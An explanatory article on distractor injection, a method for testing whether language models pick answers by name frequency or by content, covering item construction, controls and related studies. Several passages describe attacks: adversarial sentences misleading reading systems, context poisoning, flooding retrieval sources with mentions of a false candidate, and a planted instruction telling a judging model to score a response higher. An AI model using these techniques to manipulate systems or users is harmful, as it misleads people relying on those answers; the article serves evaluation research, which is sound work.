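# Distractor injection and frequency-based answer selection: testing whether a language model picks answers by content or by how often they appear

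## Two ways a model can arrive at an answer in its context

Distractor injection tests how a language model picks an answer out of a text. The tester starts with a text that contains the answer to a question, adds more and more mentions of a wrong answer, and checks whether the model changes its answer. If it does, the model may have been going by how often each answer appears. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the model was using the content of the sentences. The test has no standard version, but researchers have run several similar ones, mostly for other purposes and under other names.

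### What the model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to other words. To produce a text, the program picks one word, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next word. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but an unusual name can break into two or three. The context is everything before the token the model is about to produce: the instructions, any documents, the question, and whatever part of the answer the model has already written.

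Answering a question needs no extra machinery. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the context, on "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two:

P(Charles Darwin | question) = P(Charles | question) × P(Darwin | question, Charles)

A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a name with more tokens tends to have a lower probability, which makes it hard to compare two names. Some experimenters therefore label the candidates A and B, take the probabilities of the two letters, and rescale them to sum to one. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) does this, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) does the same with "Yes" and "No". If the two letters have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 (invented numbers),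 the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The rescaled probabilities can change a lot without changing the model's answer.

There is reason to suspect that a model might choose answers by counting. The simplest language models, n-gram models, are built by counting how often sequences of words appear. A modern large language model is a neural network and keeps no explicit tally, but it is trained to predict the next token of real texts, where a name that has appeared six times is likely to appear again. Favoring frequent names would plausibly improve its predictions in training, even though it is the wrong way to answer questions.

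### The Velm lighthouse

The following example is invented, people and place included. Suppose the context is this:

> Oskar Tarn repaired the Velm lighthouse. Ines Marrow ran the harbour office. Marrow kept the tide tables, and the fishing crews took their complaints to Marrow.

The question is who repaired the Velm lighthouse. Tarn is the true answer because the context says he repaired it. Marrow is the distractor, a false candidate of the same type (a person) whom the tester has added to the context. Each appearance of a name counts as one mention, whatever the sentence is about. Tarn has one mention and Marrow has three, so the frequency ratio, r, is 3. Seven more sentences about Marrow's paperwork, with one mention each, raise r to 10. None of them is relevant to the lighthouse. A tester could also add sentences that credit Marrow with the repair, but that would be a different experiment.

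Frequency-based selection means choosing a candidate because it appears more often, whatever the sentences around it are about. If a model works this way, its preference for Tarn should fall as r increases, until at some ratio it chooses Marrow instead. Alternatively, the model may use relational content, meaning who or what stands in which relation to what. In that case the tenth sentence about tide tables is as irrelevant as the first, so the model should still choose Tarn, and prefer it just as strongly, at a ratio of 3, 10 or 50.

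Relational content depends on how words are arranged as well as which words are present. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "Alice gives Bob a book" and "Bob gives Alice a book." Bob ends up with the book in the first and Alice in the second. Both sentences contain the same words the same number of times, so a model could not work out who has the book by counting names.

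Current models are very unlikely to choose answers by counting alone. The right answer is often not the most frequent name in an ordinary text, so a model that always gave the most frequent name would fail reading tests that current models pass easily. It is still unclear whether frequency influences the answer alongside content, and whether a model will give a wrong name that appears often enough even when the text plainly states the right one.

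### Other routes to an answer

A model can also reach Tarn, or Marrow, without either counting names or working out who did what.

The model may answer from prior knowledge, which it learned in training, without using the context. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a question that offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein and asks for a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is Fermi, but a model may answer Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity. Hu and colleagues tested eight configurations of leading models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and found error rates from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many of the errors involved facts that the same model got right in isolation. If a test used a famous lighthouse and a famous engineer, the model could keep giving the same answer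 because it remembered it from training, and a wrong answer could come from an old association rather than from anything the tester added. Using invented people removes most of this problem, which is why Schuster and colleagues used fictional entities.

The effect of position is harder to remove, because every added sentence changes where other text sits. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) kept a question and nine irrelevant documents fixed and moved the one document containing the answer through ten positions. A small Transformer (the design behind most current models) was 5.2 percentage points more accurate with that document at the beginning than in the middle, and 7.5 points more accurate with it at the end than in the middle. These results are exploratory and come from small, older models, and a different prompt template nearly erased the advantage of the beginning.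 Results from other experiments differ on which end is better. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model was most accurate with the answer text closest to the question, whereas Naphade found that the earliest documents had the most influence. The order of multiple-choice options can also matter. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters varied widely with the position of the correct option, while larger models' scores varied much less.

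In Zhou's experiments, three open models given a list of short facts located the relevant fact by its order of mention (first, second or third) and then took the answer from it. The first fact was the easiest to reach, and later ones were harder to tell apart. If the same holds for longer passages, putting ten sentences about Marrow before the sentence about Tarn could lower accuracy just by pushing Tarn's fact down the list. The frequency curve would then fall even if name frequency had no effect on the model's answers.

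Word overlap between question and text has been studied in experiments the longest. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was about a quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence said that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), such sentences cut the average F1 score of 16 reading systems, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 75% to 36%. These systems are long obsolete, but a single added sentence was enough to mislead them, so frequency is very unlikely to have been the cause.

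*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of resemblance from that of number more directly. In its experiment, a model had to retrieve a numeric code. Accuracy stayed at 100% however many other codes the context contained under a different label, such as "backup code". When the context contained 20, 50 or 100 sentences identical to the true one except for the code, accuracy fell to 0%, 7% and 0% respectively. This drop proves less than it seems to, because sentences that differ only in the code are rival claims, and a careful human reader would also have had little basis for choosing between them.

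In the lighthouse example, the words "repaired" and "Velm lighthouse" stand right next to Tarn's name. A model that only matched the words of the question and took the nearest person would therefore answer Tarn at every ratio, and its flat curve would look like that of a model that had read the text. One remedy is to reword the question. The NoLiMa benchmark, as *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes it, does this systematically. In one example, the text places a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Another remedy is to vary one cue at a time. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) tested for overlap by inserting one kind of sentence, and for position by moving an otherwise identical sentence nearer the start.

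### Frequency in the context and frequency in training

"Frequency" can mean how often a name appears in the model's context or how often it appeared in the model's training data. Distractor injection changes only the count in the context and leaves the parameters the model learned in training unchanged.

Training frequency does affect answers. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often 2,000 entities appear in the complete training text of the open OLMo models, about 7.4 trillion tokens. The models' judgments of an entity's popularity depended more on those counts than on its real-world popularity. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) manipulated exposure directly. They invented 50 mirrored pairs of people, gave three existing models further training on facts about them, and raised the relative exposure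 of one fact in steps. Preference for the matching answer rose with exposure in all three models, but the size of the rise varied widely. On their scale, it went from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

The design resembles distractor injection in that it varies the amount of exposure and measures the model's response. But the exposure happened in the training data, and it consisted of facts about people rather than bare mentions. A model could be sensitive to this kind of exposure but not to a name that appears thirty times in one prompt, or the reverse.

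Even in training data, word frequency explains a model's answers less well than one might expect. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers the one-word answers of 105 models in 96 categories. Some favourites, such as "Sahara" and "oak", made up nearly all the answers in their categories. In only 14 categories was the favourite also the answer that appears most often in text corpora. If the models had chosen answers in proportion to corpus frequency, the favourite's average share would have been 12%, but it was 63%.

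A real name can also carry several cues at once. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a paper on how models compare entities, gives the example of Mount Everest, which is more popular than most mountains and probably also appears unusually often beside the word "tallest". The names Ines Marrow and Oskar Tarn carry few such cues, if any (their surnames are strings of letters that occur elsewhere). That makes it easier to attribute a change in the answer to what the tester put in the context.

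### Where other people can add to the context

Many question-answering systems first search a collection of documents, or the web, and place the results in the model's context. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. It keeps answers current and gives the model source material, but it also lets anyone who can add pages to the collection add mentions of a particular answer.

Repetition in a context seems to influence which answer a model gives. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting tables about a fictional entity, one from a government agency and one from a social media account. The models generally favoured the government table. When the social media table appeared twice under the same account, all 13 favoured the repeated information, even though the second copy added no independent evidence. Naphade tested real web documents on contested questions and found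 that paraphrases of one argument could sway a model more than independent support.

In both experiments, the repeated text made a claim about the answer, so neither shows whether mentioning a candidate often, without any such claim, makes a model more likely to choose it. If it does, that would be more worrying in one respect, because someone could get Marrow credited with the lighthouse without publishing anything false. They could publish many true pages about Marrow's tide tables, which would contain no errors for a fact-checker to correct.

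"Distractor injection" is also the name of an attack that works differently. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted an unrelated task in the prompt. In one case, a model had to judge which of two responses was better, and one response contained a hard mathematics problem and an instruction to score that response higher if the model solved the problem. Across their experiments, such tasks reduced accuracy on the original task by up to 60%. The attack diverts the model from the question and does not depend on how often a name appears. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) uses the similar phrase "injecting distractor text" more loosely, to mean adding up to five randomly chosen sentences to a prompt. Such sentences can show whether extra text alone harms performance, but unless they name a rival candidate, there is no frequency ratio to vary.

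## Building the questions and the false answers

No published study gives a full procedure for building distractor injection items, but several related experiments have solved parts of the problem, and a tester can combine their solutions. An item is one question plus the context the model reads before answering it.

### Fictional facts or swapped values

The tester first needs facts that the model can't recall from training. They can invent everything, as with the Velm lighthouse or the fictional entities of Schuster and colleagues, or change a real fact so that the context gives Tokyo as the capital of France.

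Swapped facts are easy to produce in bulk. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, combined 218 countries with other countries' capitals to produce 47,299 prompts. However, the model may answer from prior knowledge instead of the context. If the context gives Tokyo as the capital of France and the tester adds Lima as the distractor, the model may still answer Paris. The tester has to count such answers separately because they don't show the effect of Lima's frequency.

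Fictional facts therefore seem the better choice for a test of frequency, but they take more work. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones of the same type. They wrote rules to keep the results coherent, so that events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals, and they searched the web and Wikipedia to make sure the invented names didn't exist. A language model drafted the questions and answers, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the pairs needed correction, and the annotation took about 200 hours. Items as short as the lighthouse example should need much less time, but the error rate is a good reason to have a person read every item.

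Models also did worse on the fictional versions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7 percentage points on questions whose answer is stated in the document. A tester should therefore measure baseline accuracy on the fictional items before adding distractors, because a score from a benchmark about real people would probably be too high.

### What the model answers without the context

The next step is to ask each question without the context. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this for 155 candidate facts in eight relations, such as capital, author and chemical symbol. They replaced the informative document with neutral filler and let the model generate up to 12 tokens. A fact passed if the answer contained the real value and not the planned false one. They ran the check separately for each model because models differ in which facts they get right.

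Afendulev and colleagues wanted facts the model had already learned, because they were studying what determines whether a model attributes its answer to a document or to its own knowledge. A tester using fictional facts instead wants the model to have no answer, and to favour neither Tarn nor Marrow by much if it has to choose.

Unless a model is also tested without the false statement, its lack of knowledge can be mistaken for careful reading. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement about a fact and then asked about that fact. On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the real author, as if they were faithfully following the context. But the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, couldn't name any of the authors without the false statement either, so they had no remembered answer for it to override.

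The check should use the same wording as the test. In the same experiments, rephrasing the question changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

### Choosing and matching the distractor

A distractor has to be the same type of thing as the true answer. If the question asks for a person and the distractor is a boat, the model can reject it without reading the context. The distractor may also need to be plausible. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) first made "random distractors" by borrowing the answers to other questions. Its researchers suspected that models might reject these as implausible even without knowing the right answer, so they had a large Llama model write more plausible ones. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) includes a similar prompt for having a language model write one-token distractors that are wrong but confusing.

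Afendulev and colleagues used a simpler method. They replaced each value with another real value of the same relation, such as one capital with another, using a fixed rule to pick the replacement from a list so that the tester didn't choose distractors by hand. This works less well for relations with few values. Their 21 continent facts had only six distinct answers, so the same distractors were used repeatedly.

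The two answers should also match in length. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, kept only items in which both answers were single tokens, which let them compare the model's scores for the two directly. Single-token answers are hard to get with invented surnames, so equal token counts are a reasonable substitute. However, a pair that matches for one model may not match for another, because models split words differently.

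The sentences around the names should also match in length. Afendulev and colleagues wrote seven one-sentence documents for each fact: one true, two false, two about something else of the same kind, and two neutral, such as "Snow melted slowly on the hills." All seven had the same number of tokens under a given model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the text after the document stayed in the same position whichever version the model read. In distractor injection, the same matching would let a tester replace a sentence about Marrow with a neutral one without moving the rest of the text. Exact matches are not always available. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, searched candidate names for sentences of identical length, found them for 116 of 128 items, and dropped the other 12.

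Even well-matched names may not be equally attractive to a model, so it is worth building each item twice with the roles swapped. In one version Tarn repaired the lighthouse and Marrow is the distractor, and in the other Marrow repaired it and Tarn is the distractor. Let the margin be the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the distractor. If the context adds c to the margin and the model has a standing preference b for the name Marrow, then

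margin with Tarn as the true answer = c − b

margin with Marrow as the true answer = c + b

The average is c, and the preference for the name cancels out. This assumes that the two influences add up, which is only roughly true. The tester can also count a pair as correct only when the model gets both versions right, as Cai and Cai did in some of their paired tests. A model that always answers Marrow gets half of the individual items right but none of the pairs.

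### Four kinds of distractor sentence

The question "Who repaired the Velm lighthouse?" has a subject, the Velm lighthouse, and a relation, repairing. "Subject" here means what the question is about, whatever its place in the sentence. A sentence about Marrow can share the subject, the relation, both, or neither with the question. The examples are invented.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Shared with the question | What it can test |
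|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mention | Marrow owns a boat. | Neither | Whether repeating a name is enough to change the answer |
| Same subject, another relation | Marrow visited the Velm lighthouse. | Subject | Whether the model distinguishes repairing the lighthouse from other links to it |
| Same relation, another subject | Marrow repaired the Dorn lighthouse. | Relation | Whether the model keeps track of who repaired which lighthouse |
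| Contradictory assertion | Marrow repaired the Velm lighthouse. | Both | How the model weighs a repeated claim against a single one |

The bare mention tests frequency most directly. Each added sentence of the next two kinds also strengthens Marrow's association with either the Velm lighthouse or repairing. If ten of those sentences change the answer and ten bare mentions don't, association is a better explanation than frequency.

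Sentences about the same subject need the most care. Someone who reads ten times that Marrow visited the lighthouse may reasonably wonder why Marrow was there. "Marrow painted a picture of the Velm lighthouse" is safer than a sentence about a visit, while "Marrow carried tools to the Velm lighthouse" is much worse.

The contradictory assertion differs from the first three kinds because it makes the right answer unclear. With the first three, the context describes only Tarn as having repaired the lighthouse, so Tarn is the right answer at any ratio. If the context also says that Marrow repaired it, either the two statements conflict or both people repaired it at different times, in which case the question has two right answers. If nine sentences credit Marrow and one credits Tarn, a model that answers Marrow may be counting names, or it may be treating the nine sentences as better evidence.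 The test results don't distinguish between these explanations, so it would be unfair to score the answer as an error.

The closest published counterpart to these four kinds comes from Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, who studied whether words in a prompt become more likely in the answer merely because they appeared there. One of their questions asks what color mangoes are on the inside. They put one of four contexts before it:

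- a "related" fact, that bananas are white on the inside, which has the same relation and another subject
- an "irrelevant" fact, that the capital of Canada is Ottawa
- a single "random" word, such as "Promotion"
- a "counterfactual" statement, that bananas are green on the inside.

The irrelevant and random contexts are similar to bare mentions, but Ottawa is a weaker rival than Marrow because it is not a color, while Marrow is at least the right kind of answer, a person. The counterfactual statement makes a false claim about bananas but doesn't contradict anything about mangoes, so it belongs with the sentences about another subject.

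The meanings of the labels vary between papers. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) follows the method of Niu and colleagues and uses the same four names. But its example of a counterfactual context is "The capital of Germany is Munich", followed by a question about the capital of Germany. That is a contradictory assertion, so a result about "counterfactual" distractors can mean quite different things in different papers.

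Zheng and Shi worked only with the third kind, using true facts, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Their 858 subject-answer pairs cover 19 relations, from capitals to the materials objects are made of, so the set is a useful source of templates.

None of these three sets can be used unchanged in a distractor injection test, because the context never contains the true answer. The model has to recall Beijing from memory, so the test would set the distractor against prior knowledge instead of against another statement in the text. The frequency ratio would also require dividing by zero, since the true answer has no mentions. A tester who borrows the sentences has to add one that gives the true answer.

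One experiment in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* includes it. The model reads 300 records, and exactly one answers a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The other 299 are either notes about unrelated objects, other sorts of facts from the same fictional world, records of other characters' castles, or records of other Baratheons' castles. The last two kinds keep the relation and change the subject. All three models scored somewhat lower with the other characters' castles than with the other Baratheons' castles, although the samples were small. A tester choosing between "the Dorn lighthouse" and "the Old Velm lighthouse" therefore shouldn't assume that the more similar name is the stronger distraction. Padding kept the distractor records at a fixed number of words. The characters are famous, so the models may have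 drawn on memory, a limitation noted in the paper. The experiment also varies the kind of distractor but not how often any one false answer appears.

### Succeeding by exclusion

Cai and Cai studied whether a model can still recover a piece of information after they remove the line that stated it from the model's working memory. In a typical case, the removed line set a register (a named slot in a log) to either "online" or "offline", and the model could still see a decoy line containing one of those two words. When a test has only two possible answers, if the decoy always contains the wrong one, a model that has retained nothing can still get every question right by choosing the other.

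They fixed this by sampling the decoy's value independently of the true answer, so that the two agree about half the time. In an audit of 256 items, the two agreed in 132 and differed in 124. Always copying the decoy would have scored 51.6%, and always contradicting it 48.4%. The model scored 89.5%, so it was clearly doing more than either. But it got 123 of 124 items right when the decoy was the opposite of the true answer, and only 106 of 132 when they agreed. Ruling out the decoy's value gives the wrong answer when they agree, so 80% is a better estimate of how often the model recovered the true value than the roughly 99% it would have scored with opposite decoys alone.

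Distractor injection can have the same problem, because the repeated name is always wrong. Suppose a model tends to avoid the most frequent name, or picks the other person as the repairer because Marrow was busy in the harbour office. It would answer Tarn at every ratio, and the tester would mistake its flat frequency curve for immunity to repetition.

The same fix should work here, though this is a recommendation, not an established part of the test. The tester randomly picks which name to repeat, regardless of which candidate is the true answer. In some items Tarn then both repairs the lighthouse and gets the extra sentences about boats and tide tables, so a model that avoids frequent names will get those items wrong. A third candidate also helps, because ruling out Marrow still leaves two people to choose between.

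### Signs of a bad item

A model that does well without the context is the clearest warning that the wrong options are too easy to rule out. When working with real conversations, Cai and Cai first borrowed wrong options from other questions. A model that saw only the question and the two options gave the right one an average probability of 0.727, where 0.5 would mean no preference. They then had a model write new wrong options for each question and kept the ones that brought this figure close to 0.5.

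Stray mentions are another problem. Cai and Cai altered the same conversations by replacing a value in the passages officially marked as evidence, which left 1,210 mentions of the old value elsewhere, across 36 of 62 items. In a frequency test, even a few leftover mentions can change the ratio a lot. If the tester plans ten mentions of Marrow and one of Tarn, two forgotten mentions of Tarn reduce r from 10 to about 3.3. The tester should count the names in the finished text, and avoid pronouns and descriptions such as "the harbour clerk", which may or may not affect the model like another mention of the name.

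Sometimes the distractor is also a correct answer. Fouilhé and colleagues left out pairs where this was true of the false capital, which can happen when a country has more than one capital. In the lighthouse example, "Marrow led the crew at the Velm lighthouse" would arguably make Marrow a correct answer too.

An item is also unusable if the model gets it wrong before the tester adds any distractors, because the distractors can't then turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zheng and Shi applied a version of this rule, but they also required the distractor to lower the model's preference for the true answer by a set amount, and 1,722 of 2,280 test cases passed. The added requirement suited their search for the parts of the model that produce the effect. It would be a serious mistake in a test of immunity, because it removes the items on which the distractor had no effect.

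## Raising the frequency of a false answer step by step

Once the items exist, the tester adds mentions of the distractor in steps and keeps everything else as constant as possible. No published study appears to have done this at stated multiples such as 2, 5 and 10 times the true answer's frequency. The closest precedent is *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, in which Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) put zero to five sentences about one person after a single sentence about another. The design recommended here borrows from their work and from related experiments.

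### Counting mentions

The frequency ratio is r = D / T, where D is the number of mentions of the distractor in the context and T is the number of mentions of the true answer.

What counts as a mention depends on what the model has to produce. In one of Gautam and colleagues' examples, an accountant has eaten a big meal "so her stomach was full", and the model later has to fill in the accountant's pronoun. The candidate answers are pronouns, so "her" is a mention of the true answer and "their", in a sentence about a taxpayer, is a mention of the false one. The sentence "Their sleep had been fitful" adds another mention of the false answer without naming the taxpayer. With one pronoun per sentence, r runs from 0 to 5. *GRUFF* (2026), a German version of the test, points out that counting is harder in German, where grammatical gender gives the model a further clue to the right pronoun.

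In the lighthouse example, the answers are surnames, so "Marrow's" counts as an occurrence, and so does a second "Marrow" in the same sentence. Using the surname alone everywhere is simplest, because the tester then counts the same string the model has to give.

Names in the instructions, the question and the answer options count too, because the model reads them. If the passage mentions Marrow 20 times and Tarn twice, r is 10, but listing both names as options makes it 21/3, or 7. An open question avoids this because it lists no options. A model that reasons in writing before it answers will add mentions that the tester can't control, so r should be calculated from the context as it stands when the model starts writing.

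### A series of 24 sentences

Suppose every context has 24 sentences. Two mention Tarn. One says that Tarn repaired the Velm lighthouse, and the other says only that Tarn kept bees. Depending on the context, another 0, 2, 4, 10 or 20 sentences mention Marrow once each, but none of them is about repairs or lighthouses. The rest are neutral sentences that name nobody.

| Marrow sentences | Tarn sentences | Neutral sentences | r with an open question | r with both names as options |
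|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 22 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 3.67 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 |

Because of the sentence about bees, Tarn, like Marrow, appears in a sentence unrelated to the question. The model also can't find Tarn by looking for the name that appears only once.

At a ratio of 1, both names appear equally often, so a model that only counted would have to guess. At every higher ratio, it would answer Marrow. The step from 0 to 1 differs from the others because it introduces a competing name, and a model might do worse with any second person in the text, however rarely that person appears. To measure the effect of frequency, the tester should therefore compare the higher ratios with r = 1 and use r = 0 only as a baseline.

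The five contexts should also be nested. The context at r = 2 keeps both Marrow sentences from r = 1 in the same places and swaps two more neutral sentences for Marrow sentences, so each step changes as little as possible. The tester should fix the counts before arranging the sentences. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) does this with streams of letters: a formula sets the exact number of each letter, and the program then shuffles them. (In that task the right answer is the more frequent letter, so counting is what the model is supposed to do.)

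One series can't show whether the model responds to the ratio r or to the number of Marrow mentions. A sixth context, with its 24 places filled by 20 Marrow sentences and 4 Tarn sentences, would help distinguish the two because it halves r to 5 without changing Marrow's count.

### Keeping the length fixed

Replacing neutral sentences with Marrow sentences that have the same number of tokens raises r while keeping length and distance the same. It would be simpler to start with the two Tarn sentences and keep adding sentences about Marrow, giving contexts of 2, 4, 6, 12 and 22 sentences, or 2 + 2r. But the mentions and the amount of text would then rise together, so either could cause a fall in accuracy. Gautam and colleagues' series has this problem because each added sentence moves the accountant further from the gap the model has to fill. They acknowledge that the distance might make the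 model forget the right pronoun.

Researchers disagree about how much context length matters on its own. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse even when the added text was only whitespace. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one sentence stating a secret code among neutral text, such as random words or one repeated sentence. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 100% of the time in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When sentences stating other codes took up the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

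Part of the disagreement seems to be about filler. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of whitespace cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Whitespace is therefore a poor control for length. Masking is also a poor control, since it hides the filler from the model but leaves a gap in the position numbers. In the code task, masking the filler lowered the score by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. *MUDDLE* (2026) supports Liu's finding that content matters more than length. Random documents left GPT-5 mini close to its baseline, while on-topic documents of the same length lowered its score slightly.

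A context of 24 short sentences has only a few hundred tokens, so length alone would probably do little harm. But keeping the length fixed is easy, and otherwise length and the frequency of the false answer can increase together by accident. Liu's competing sentences assigned codes to randomly chosen things, so longer contexts also contained more sentences that gave a wrong code for the thing in the question, rising from an average of 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768.

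### The First Drop of Ink

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports the most extensive experiment that holds context length fixed, and it varies the proportion of misleading documents. Each context contained one passage with the answer to a question, and other passages of about 100 to 150 tokens filled the rest. The "hard" ones were Wikipedia passages on the same topic, which the researchers checked with GPT-4o mini to remove any that contained the answer. The remaining space held either "easy" filler, which repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, or random Wikipedia passages. The researchers raised the hard share from 0% to 100% in twelve steps, shuffled the passages, and tested four models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions per setting.

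Accuracy usually fell fastest at the beginning. These are the results at 128,000 tokens for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with easy filler:

| Model | 0% hard | 1% | 10% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 0.63 |
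| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0.50 |

The drop ratio is the share of the total loss that occurs in the first 10%:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

A straight-line decline would give 0.1. (The paper's text attributes the 0.58 to Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy figures give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.) The size of the effect depends on the questions. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the ratio was 0.32 on one of the other question sets and 0.67 on another.

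Gao and colleagues explain the shape by attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next prediction. The weights sum to one, so passages compete for them. If p is the hard share, the attention left for the right passage is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the weight the distractors would have if all were filler, b is the weight they would have if all were hard, and c is the weight of everything else, all relative to the weight of the right passage. Because b is larger than a, the value falls as p rises, and it falls fastest at the start. The researchers estimated from measurements in Llama-3.1-8B that a token in a hard passage gets about 340 times the weight of an easy filler token. At p = 0.1, the hard passages would then account for 34/(34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the weight on all the distractors, so adding more hard passages could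 raise that share only slightly.

A 24-sentence series probably wouldn't show the same shape. A context of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 1,000 passages, so the "first drop" of 10% is about 100 misleading passages against one correct one. At 4,000 tokens, where 10% is about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same questions didn't fall between 0% hard passages (89.0%) and 10% (89.5%), though it was down to 82.5% at 100%. The hard passages also didn't have to name the same wrong answer, so their share isn't a frequency ratio. Still, the result is a good reason to test low ratios closely, for example by adding a context with a single Marrow sentence (r = 0.5).

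The same paper shows that a series of tests can be misleading when context length changes between steps. In one experiment, the researchers shortened contexts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens by removing only hard passages, and in a second they removed passages at random. Accuracy improved almost equally in both until about 47,000 tokens remained. If they had run only the first experiment, they could easily have attributed the improvement to removing misleading text, when most of it came from shortening the context.

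### Choosing the filler

Even at a fixed length, the number of neutral sentences still falls from 22 to 2 as r increases. This matters because neutral text often affects the answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues placed filler between a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and a question about the same capital. Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer 29% of the time with no filler and 93% of the time after 128 tokens of prose about plant cells. When the filler was sentences about the capitals of other countries, the false answer became less common as the filler grew longer in nearly all the Pythia models. But the plant-cell text also made the false answer less common in some models, by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3.

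Those false statements competed with memorized capitals, so filler may affect items about invented people less. However, filler also mattered in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the answer was in the text. With no hard passages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.0% at 128,000 tokens when the filler was the repeated sentences and 44.5% when it was random Wikipedia passages. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) suggests one reason filler is hard to neutralize. The parts of a model that locate an answer were mostly unaffected by unrelated text, but the text still changed processing elsewhere in the model.

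The tester should therefore run the whole series with at least two kinds of filler, such as sentences about weather and about furniture. If accuracy falls in the same way with both as r increases, the loss of one particular filler is unlikely to be the cause.

### Balancing early and late positions

Even when the sentences are shuffled, a model that chooses by position can look as if it chooses by frequency. Suppose a model always answers with the last person named. With two Tarn sentences and D Marrow sentences in random order, the chance that Tarn comes last is 2/(2 + D), which equals 1/(1 + r). The model would get 50% right at r = 1, 33% at r = 2, 17% at r = 5 and 9% at r = 10. A model that always chose the first person named would produce the same curve.

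A better method is to fix which name comes first and which comes last. In one version of each item, the Tarn sentences are in places 1 and 9, and a Marrow sentence is in place 24 at every ratio from 1 up. The tester then reverses the order of all 24 sentences to make a second version, which puts Marrow first and Tarn last. Swapping the two Tarn sentences in each of these versions makes four, with the sentence about the repair in places 1, 9, 16 and 24. A model that always chose the first name, or always the last, would get half the versions right at every ratio from 1 to 10, so its curve would be flat over that range. The sentences have to make sense in any order, which is another reason to avoid pronouns.

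Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their items lack this control. The correct pronoun always comes first, so a model could answer every item correctly by repeating the first pronoun. A model that repeated the last one would be wrong whenever an item had a distractor.

The latest sentence also may not have the most influence. Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer 92.5% of the time when Fouilhé and colleagues put the false statement before the 128 tokens of plant-cell prose, but only 40.7% of the time when they put it after the prose, directly before the question. When the filler was sentences about other capitals, the false statement typically had the least effect in the middle.

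### Copies, paraphrases and many different names

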